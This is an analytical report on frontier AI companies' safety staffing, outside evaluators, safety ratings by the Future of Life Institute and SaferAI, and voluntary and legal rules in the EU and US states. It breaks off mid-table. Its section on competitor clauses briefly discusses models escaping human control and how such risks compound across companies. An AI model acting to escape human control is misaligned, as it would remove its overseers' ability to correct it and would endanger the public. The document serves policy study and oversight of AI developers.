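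Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that the arrangement could not work. He thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the company, and noted that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants.

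His point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and METR has only the right to publish. His doubts about independence are reasonable too, but METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for this work, although it received free use of the company's models. A critic with no friends in the industry might be more independent but understand much less of what Anthropic's staff showed them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.

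Accenture could add far more people. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies said they expected to invest at least $1 billion each in evaluation capacity over five years. For Anthropic, that is $200 million a year, or about 3% of its annual personnel spending at the rate of the first half of 2026. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, that would pay for 400, more than Olson counted at four companies, though much of the money may go to computing. Accenture's staff would test models, safeguards and alignment. Anthropic conceded that nobody had settled how to fund such evaluators or what they should be allowed to see.

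OpenAI followed in November 2026, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators should be counted separately from a company's safety staff. Adding them to the headcount would credit a company for work it does not control, and METR's staff could be counted at both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR says it has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind and Meta. The supply of people who can do this work is limited, and an evaluator that hires a researcher from a company's safety team makes that person's work more independent but does not increase the total number of people doing it.

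Outside evaluators are most useful for finding what a company's own staff have missed or would rather not report. Their findings can do little to affect a release if the public sees them only after the launch, so OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is more worrying than its right to redact.

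## What the outside ratings measure and how the companies scored

Two nonprofits regularly score frontier developers on safety: the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, a French organisation that specialises in risk management. Critics of xAI and Meta often cite these scores, but neither organisation scores companies on how many safety staff they have. The institute grades what companies do and disclose, while SaferAI grades what they promise in their safety frameworks.

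### How the Future of Life Institute makes its index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates nine companies on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Each indicator is a specific practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report safety flaws.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, by staff and by outsiders |
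| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for finding and reducing risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation |

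The institute chooses the companies mainly by how well their models rank on a public leaderboard, and includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collect system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and email each company the survey, which had 35 questions in 2026.

Outside experts then grade the evidence. The seven reviewers in July 2026 included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well and decide how much weight to give each indicator. They grade against an absolute standard, so one company's good grade doesn't lower another's.

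The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. The four indicators on existential safety together therefore count for as much as the ten on information sharing. The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. If three reviewers gave a company D, D- and F in one domain, its score in that domain would be the average of 1.0, 0.7 and 0, or 0.57.

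The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades. The institute appears to round down when it converts an average to a letter. xAI's overall score of 0.65 in July 2026 became an F because a D- starts at 0.7. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points, and the institute's report gives it a C in one place and a C+ in another.

### The scores since 2024

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
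| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | D+ | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | F | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | D- | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |

The first edition is only loosely comparable with the others, because the institute has since changed its reviewers and some of its indicators. Since July 2025 the top three have kept the same order, and Anthropic's score has changed by no more than 0.03. xAI stayed slightly ahead of Meta throughout 2025, then its score fell by almost half in seven months.

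xAI's low grades had causes beyond the gaps in its dangerous-capability evaluations. Users had made Grok produce sexual images of children and undress people in photographs, and the company's safety framework named nobody with the authority to make decisions. The reviewers credited Meta with more evaluations, by its own staff and by outsiders, and with strong analysis of how attackers might use its models. Meta lost ground on current harms, where one reviewer cited its record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding.

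The rankings make some of these changes look larger than they were. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth between the last two editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But in December 2025 the companies ranked fourth to eighth scored within 0.19 points of each other, so a small change in score could move a company several places.

### How safety staff affect the grades

None of the 37 indicators is a count of staff. The survey's staffing answers go to the reviewers, who decide how much they matter.

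The indicator closest to safety staffing is technical safety research, which the institute measures by what companies publish. It is one of four indicators for existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in July 2026, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI an F. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, and placed them above the rest only for their research records and support for outside researchers. Existential safety is probably the domain where a large research team helps a company most, but it makes up only a sixth of the total score.

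Reviewers can also give credit for a safety team without knowing its size. Z.ai and the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud have not published safety frameworks, but some reviewers raised the companies' framework grades slightly because both have dedicated safety teams.

By contrast, the institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and no continuing engagement with existential safety. xAI was the only one of the five companies for which the institute listed no progress.

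The finding about the team is weaker evidence than a headcount, because the institute did not define "meaningful". Someone reading xAI's public documents might well not count Olson's two or three people as a meaningful team. The finding fits the other evidence of a tiny staff, but it doesn't show whether xAI had three safety staff or fifteen who published nothing.

### Whether the survey explains the swap between xAI and Meta

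xAI answered the survey for both editions in 2025 but not in 2026, and Meta did the reverse. Answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. When the institute released the December 2025 edition, Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the participation of five companies a win for transparency.

This indicator has a small direct effect on a company's score. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally and gave an A for answering and an F for not answering, answering would add 0.4 points to the score in that domain and about 0.07 points to the overall score. xAI led Meta by 0.07 in December 2025, so returning the survey could by itself explain its higher rank.

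By July 2026 Meta was ahead of xAI by 0.67 points, a total swing of 0.74. If xAI lost 0.07 points by not answering and Meta gained 0.07 by answering, the indicator would account for less than a fifth of that swing.

The indirect effect could be larger, because reviewers also use the answers as evidence in other domains. Sixteen of the 35 questions are about whistleblowing policies, which fall under governance. A company that sends no answers gives reviewers less to credit, and the institute wrote that the weaker companies' governance grades were based largely on an absence of evidence.

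| Domain | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | D | D- | D | D+ |
| Current harms | F | F | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | C | D | D- | D+ |

xAI's grades fell most in governance and information sharing, the two domains that seem to depend most on the survey. As an extreme case, suppose the survey caused every change in those two domains at both companies. Judging by the letters, xAI would have lost about 0.33 points overall by not answering, and Meta would have gained about 0.15 by answering. Without those changes, Meta would have scored about 1.17 in July 2026 and xAI about 0.98. These figures are rough, since the letters hide the exact averages.

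Even then, Meta would have been ahead. The survey could account for up to about two-thirds of the swing, and perhaps for xAI finishing seventh instead of fifth. The rest of the swing has other causes, including Meta's better grades and xAI's worse grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks.

Two of the eight reviewers from December 2025 also left and one joined, so some grades may have changed because different people were grading. The institute added two indicators on current harms, covering safety incidents and military use. These can't explain xAI's fall, because it already had an F in current harms, but they may have contributed to Meta's lower grade there.

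### How SaferAI scores risk management

SaferAI rates AI companies on risk management, which means finding possible dangers, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing the risk to that level and checking that the measures work. In its first ratings, published in October 2024, xAI scored lowest at 0% and Meta scored 14%, according to Chow's TIME article on the second round in July 2025, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

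*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and gives the results of a later round. SaferAI's researchers read only a company's safety framework and mark it against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack.

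Each criterion receives one of seven marks, from 0% if the framework doesn't mention the practice to 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (reducing them with safeguards) and governance. Two researchers assigned the initial marks and two others checked them for consistency.

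The last four columns show the dimension scores from the December 2025 round.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
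| xAI | 18% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

No company came close to a good score. The median score among the twelve companies in the December round was 18%, and a hypothetical company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. Stelling and colleagues thought low scores might be natural for such a young field.

SaferAI updated its analysis again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so these scores are not its latest. Anthropic and Meta have replaced the frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025.

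xAI's rise from 0% to 18% shows how little the score depends on staffing. By July 2025 xAI had published a draft framework, which can earn marks however few people work on safety, and it declared only four safety staff that month. The final version, published in August 2025, left out the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, which may be one reason the score slipped to 16%.

xAI also did better than its total suggests on some dimensions. It matched Google DeepMind on identifying and analysing risks and beat it on governance. It came last among the five because of its 5% for treatment, the part of a framework that describes safeguards.

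### Why Meta outscored Google DeepMind

Meta's lead in the December round was one point. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's in October 2024.

Between the two rounds, SaferAI changed which documents it read. In 2024 it read all the public documents it could find, including system cards and research papers. From 2025 it read only the frameworks, because companies differ greatly in how much they publish and a paper may describe something a company did only once. The change was bound to hurt Google DeepMind's score, because the company publishes a great deal of safety research.

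Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few solid commitments. He also called the release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure".

Meta's framework was more concrete, describing scenarios in which an attacker might use a model to cause a catastrophe and giving more detail about monitoring a model after release. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies, and xAI came second with 31%. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on conditional phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", but it covered more types of risk and scored higher than Meta on risk treatment.

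Other ratings put the two companies in the opposite order. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that also considers research and testing, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, but in December 2025 its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ in that domain and Meta a D+. Meta's one-point lead means very little when two groups of graders using similar criteria disagreed about which framework was better.

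### The ratings beside the staffing figures

The ranks below count only the five companies. The staff figures are Olson's estimates, or follow from them.

| Company | Safety staff, March 2026 | Rank, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Rank, SaferAI, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Part of about 170 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of about 170 | 3 | 4 |
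| Meta | Not counted | 4 | 3 |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | 5 | 5 |

xAI is the only company whose position is clear in all three columns. Anthropic leads both ratings although OpenAI seems to have more safety staff. Meta can't be placed by staffing at all, though it very probably has more safety staff than xAI.

The order of the lowest-scoring companies has also changed, with no sign of a matching change in staff. xAI scored higher than Meta in both 2025 editions of the institute's index, although Meta had run trials with human volunteers as early as 2024 and xAI declared four safety staff in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 between December 2025 and July 2026, even though it closed its Mission Alignment team in that period.

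Some of what the ratings measure requires staff. A company can't earn a good grade for risk assessment without evaluators to run the tests, or for technical safety research without researchers. Very low grades over several editions, together with a lack of published work, are therefore reasonable evidence of a small safety staff. But the ratings do little to distinguish a company with 80 safety staff from one with 200.

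### Criticisms of the ratings

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it is not a neutral observer. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement, but none of their leaders had, and nobody at Meta or xAI had.

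Existential safety is a larger example of the institute's priorities. It counts for a sixth of the score, although the institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy. The domain also attracts attention, as when *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) led with the failing grades that Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had received in it.

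Outside reviewers assign the grades, and the institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest. Its campaigning can't explain the order of the five companies, because the July 2026 letter grades would still put Anthropic first, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, if existential safety were left out. Hostility to xAI would also be an odd motive, since Musk signed the 2023 letter. Still, the institute chooses both the indicators and the reviewers. Several reviewers are prominent in debates about AI risk, so a harsh standard for the whole industry is to be expected.

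Google DeepMind also objected that the ratings reward what companies disclose. A spokesperson told TIME in July 2025 that the two ratings "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This complaint is fair for SaferAI, which reads only one document per company, but less convincing for the institute, because Google DeepMind had not answered its survey for that edition. After the company took part in December 2025, its score rose from 1.76 to 2.08.

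The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both accept that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The Institute says this is because companies control what they disclose. For example, it can't assess how much a company spends on protecting model weights, because companies rarely publish this. SaferAI says it chose practices that companies ought to document in public, so a vague framework deserves a low score whatever happens inside the company.

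Ratings based on disclosure can also be too generous. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method may overrate a company that promises a lot and does little. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework promised to share evaluation results. SaferAI checks whether a company has described a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set far too high.

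The third objection is that very few people decide the grades. Not all of the institute's seven reviewers grade every domain. If four people graded a domain and one of them changed a company's grade from F to C, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.08, which is more than the gap between xAI and Meta in December 2025. The institute publishes the evidence and summarises the reviewers' comments, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one severe reviewer is responsible for a result. Anthropic's score stayed stable through three editions despite changes to the panel, which suggests that individual reviewers matter less than this example implies, at least for the highest scorers.

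SaferAI is more open about its scoring. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it publishes the score, the relevant quotations and its reasoning. But it too has a conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third of the twelve companies with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

Defenders of the ratings value them mainly for the pressure they put on companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who served on the institute's first panel, told TIME that such indexes help hold companies to their commitments and encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all began answering the institute's survey after earlier editions had graded them without their answers. A company might also respond to the pressure by writing better documents, which is much cheaper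 than hiring researchers.

Customers can't use either rating to determine which model is safest to use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) called the institute's index more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a newer index that tests how reliably the models themselves refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common tricks. This index comes closer to measuring the results of product safety work, but it provides almost no information about how many people a developer employs on alignment research.

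## What voluntary commitments and laws say about safety staff

None of the main commitments and laws covering the five companies sets a minimum number of safety staff. The voluntary commitments mention resources but give no figure. The US state laws require documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, yearly audits. A company with very few safety staff could therefore comply if those staff could finish the work.

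### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) comes closest to a staffing rule where it commits them to assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the management of severe risks. It sets no standard for what is sufficient. The companies also promised to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks, but a company with a very small safety team could arguably meet that promise by adding one person a year.

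The signatories promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, including the one on resources. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm from revealing it would outweigh the benefit to society. A rounded headcount would be of hardly any use to criminals or rivals, so on a strict reading the companies should publish one. xAI gave its number once, in 2025, and the other four have not given theirs.

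Each company also had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024. Meta published its framework about a week before the deadline. xAI had only a draft in February and finished it in August.

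The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, counted Meta and xAI among the majority of signatories that had not met every part of the promise. The commitments require companies to publish a document and list what it must contain, such as thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. By December 2025 all five companies had frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared those of twelve companies and found all nine common elements in Meta's but only six in xAI's. The missing elements included a timetable for evaluations, which is probably the element most likely to make a company employ evaluators.

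No regulator can enforce the Seoul commitments, so a company that breaks them risks only bad publicity.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act.

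The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code, goes further on resources than the Seoul commitments. Measure 8.2 requires managers to oversee the allocation of resources "appropriate for the systemic risks" of their models. These include staff, money, information and computing power, so hiring researchers without giving them the computing power for their experiments would not be enough. The code does not specify how much of each is required.

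An appendix on evaluations is more specific. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for, which a member might show with a relevant doctorate or three years of relevant work. The teams must have "adequate staffing" and enough time. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, the closest any of these texts comes to a measurable minimum.

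The code also covers who is in charge of risk. One sure way to meet this part is to follow a set structure in which at least one executive monitors risk and isn't also responsible for research or products. Since signing the code, OpenAI has put research and safety under one vice-president, so it would need another executive to monitor risk if it used this structure. It may already have one. Smaller companies can follow a simpler structure.

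Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. It said that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported.

| Company | Framework by 10 February 2025 | EU safety and security chapter |
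| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes, since December 2023 | Signed |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2023 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, since May 2024 | Signed, as Google |
| Meta | Yes, about a week early | Refused |
| xAI | Draft only | Signed |

xAI therefore accepted the promise on resources in the same month that it declared four safety staff, while Meta, which very probably has more, rejected it. A signature is a poor guide to staffing.

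It may also be a poor guide to compliance. Signatories must describe in their frameworks how they divide responsibility for risk, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July 2026 that xAI's framework named nobody with authority to make decisions. That doesn't prove a breach, because the code allows a company to publish a shortened version and give the regulator the full one.

### What the AI Act requires of Meta

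Meta still has to obey the act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for companies with the most advanced models: evaluating the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. These duties apply whether or not a company has signed the code, and none of them sets a staffing level.

A company that hasn't signed the code must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). The Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to the code. By not signing, Meta avoided a promise on resources, but it has to persuade the Commission's AI Office that its own methods are good enough. It may have to answer more questions as a result, and the office could ask how many people tested a Meta model.

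The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The AI Office, the regulator, also has a staffing problem. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team enforcing the act to grow to 200. They gave no such number for companies, but their reasons for a larger unit apply there too, since the regulator and the companies need the same rare specialists and compete for them.

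### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. All three put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and Illinois include the revenue of affiliates, so xAI counts as a large developer because it belongs to SpaceX. The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so it might not cover a company that trained a very capable model with less computing power.

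| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
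| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Minimum safety staff | None | None | None |

California's law came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis called the new law a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, according to Mayer Brown (2025). They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

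New York rewrote its law to match California's more closely. The state's Department of Financial Services makes and enforces the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could in principle ask about staffing in the disclosures developers must file.

A company has to follow the framework it publishes, so a staffing promise in it could become legally binding. If Meta wrote that 50 evaluators would test every model and then used ten, California could fine it. A cautious legal department therefore has good reason to leave such promises out. The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is also small compared with the savings from hiring fewer people. If a safety specialist costs $500,000 a year, a company that avoided hiring ten would save $5 million a year. Repeated violations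 could lead to much larger fines.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to checking whether safety staff have any power. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". An auditor could report, for example, that one overworked manager was in charge of everything. The company must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, but it may remove trade secrets, and it might argue that these include staff numbers.

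Auditors can't have a financial stake in the company, and the company can't make their pay depend on the result. They must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The Illinois law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This resembles a definition of safety staff, but the law doesn't require a company to employ any. A company with four safety staff may have only about four protected employees, and it is unclear whether an engineer who spends one day a week on safety would qualify. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting process, but anonymity is hard to maintain if only four people could have written the complaint.

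There are good arguments against a legal minimum number of safety staff. A company could meet it by relabelling content moderators as safety staff, and a fixed number would soon be out of date for a company that doubles in size every year. But lawmakers have set such minimums for other dangerous work. US nuclear regulations specify how many licensed operators a power plant needs on each shift. That rule is easier to write because reactor operators, unlike AI safety researchers, have a licence and a defined job.

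### A year's work for four people

Suppose a company has four safety staff in 2028, the number xAI declared in 2025. It counts as a large developer in all three states and has signed the EU's safety chapter. That year, it launches a new flagship model in January and a much more capable version in July, and has one serious security breach.

A company can use one framework for all four sets of rules, and can use its system card as the transparency report that the states require. The EU's regulator gets a longer model report with each launch, including at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

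Testing takes much more time. The code requires every signatory to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The table assumes that two people spend 20 business days on each danger before each launch. The 20 days comes from the code, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

| Task | Times a year | Person-days |
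| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing for the four dangers | 2 | 320 |
| Testing whether safeguards hold up against attack | 2 | 120 |
| Writing model reports and system cards | 2 | 80 |
| Assessing and summarising risks from internal use | 4 | 60 |
| Reviewing the framework | 1 | 30 |
| Helping the Illinois auditor | 1 | 30 |
| Investigating and reporting the breach | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 680 |

Four people work about 880 days a year between them. With two major launches, they would have 200 days left, less than one full-time job, for building filters, monitoring how people use the released models and doing any alignment research. A third launch would add 260 days of work and bring the total to 940, more than the team has.

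Timing could be a problem even with two launches. Working in two pairs, the four would need eight weeks to test for the four dangers before each release, so the company would have to hold a finished model for that long or test an unfinished one. The breach would interrupt them with little warning. Illinois would normally require a report only if the breach had led to death or injury, and the company would have 72 hours to send it. The EU would require a report within five days even if nobody was hurt. The company would then have to update the EU every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

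Four people would also struggle to cover the expertise needed, which ranges from virology to deception in language models, though they might manage with enough outside help. The code requires outside evaluators unless the new model is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. A small company could give these evaluators much of the testing, leave the filings to its lawyers, automate some of the remaining work and rely on earlier assessments that still hold.

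The state laws alone would require far less. Under them, a large developer must carry out the assessments described in its own framework, so one that promised only a few automated tests would have to run only those, and the 440 days of testing in the table might shrink to a few weeks. Of these instruments, only the EU code would let a regulator tell xAI that four people are too few, and the regulator would have to base its argument on the word "appropriate".

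## Whether xAI and Meta lowered the industry's safety investment

The claim that xAI and Meta lowered the industry's safety investment could mean that they lowered the minimum, lowered the average, or caused the companies that invest most to cut back. Only the third would mean that they made other companies' models less safe, and it is the hardest to prove.

### How the average can fall when nobody cuts

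Suppose that three leading companies each employ 2,000 people, 100 of them on safety. A fourth company starts training frontier models with 1,000 employees, four of them on safety. The last column shows what would happen if the leaders then cut their safety teams by a fifth. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Before | Fourth company joins | Leaders also cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest share of staff on safety | 5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
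| Average of the companies' shares | 5% | 3.85% | 3.1% |
| Share at each leader | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Safety staff in the industry | 300 | 304 | 244 |

The average drops by more than a fifth when the fourth company joins, although the leaders have changed nothing and the industry has gained four safety staff. Someone who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that the leaders had become careless.

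Olson's rough figures suggest that xAI lowered the average only slightly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 370 safety staff among roughly 12,500 employees in March 2026, or 3.0%. If xAI had 1,000 employees, including its three safety staff, adding it would bring the share down to 2.8%. A simple average of the companies' shares would fall further, because xAI would count as much as OpenAI. This calculation leaves out Meta because no count of its safety staff is available.

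xAI probably set a new minimum among the five companies, and Meta probably did not. Across the whole industry even xAI's place at the bottom is uncertain, because DeepSeek and the French company Mistral scored below it in the July 2026 AI Safety Index and neither has given a headcount. A low minimum is dangerous in itself, because a harmful model from one careless company could hurt people however careful the others are. But it doesn't show that anyone else cut back.

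### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause is the most direct way for one company's low safety standards to affect another's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included one since April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model that crosses one of the framework's danger thresholds without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. When OpenAI introduced the clause, it presented it as a response to changes among frontier developers, without naming any of them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life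 Institute.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found similar reasoning, explicit or implicit, in at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI's framework was not one of the six.

The argument for such a clause rests on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's chatbot, a strict filter on OpenAI's chatbot may protect nobody, but it would still cost money and annoy legitimate users.

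Williams and colleagues found this reasoning intuitive but unreliable. A company would have to know how capable its rival's model is and how good the rival's safeguards are, and companies struggle to judge even their own. The terrorist might not know which chatbot has the weak filter, or might get more help by using two models together. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a second company that drops its protections exposes more people to the same harm.

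The argument is weakest for loss of control. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a second such model could double the probability. If five companies each released one and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be about 4.9%, yet each company could truthfully say that it had added only about one percentage point.

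Williams and colleagues warned that comparing risk with competitors "enables the least responsible actor to set the industry baseline". If one company ignored safety norms, the others could lower their safeguards to keep up, a pattern often called a race to the bottom. The change could also be gradual, with each company making small cuts that look reasonable on their own. They compared this with aviation, where they doubted that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

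xAI and Meta could both trigger such a clause, in different ways. xAI could do it by releasing a very capable model with weak filters. Meta could do it by releasing a model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguards themselves. Meta also weighs a model's benefits against its risks when it decides how to release it. Williams and colleagues pointed out that other companies that use Meta's models for comparison might lower their own safeguards as a result. But Llama models usually trailed the leaders' best, which limited how often a rival could use them as an excuse. Mistral and several Chinese companies also release model weights.

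A competitor clause allows a company to reduce its safeguards, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under its clause. The clause does not cover staffing, and a company that applied it honestly might need more evaluators to test the rival's model.

### The weakened pause pledges

A pause pledge is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model that the company cannot make safe enough. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some had made them depend on what competitors do. One comment from its review panel was that the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

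xAI had less to weaken. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting the development of a model in the frameworks of the other four companies but not in xAI's, which had conditions only for halting a release.

Anthropic made the most prominent change. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was not claiming that xAI, Meta or any other company had already forced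 it to cut back.

An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
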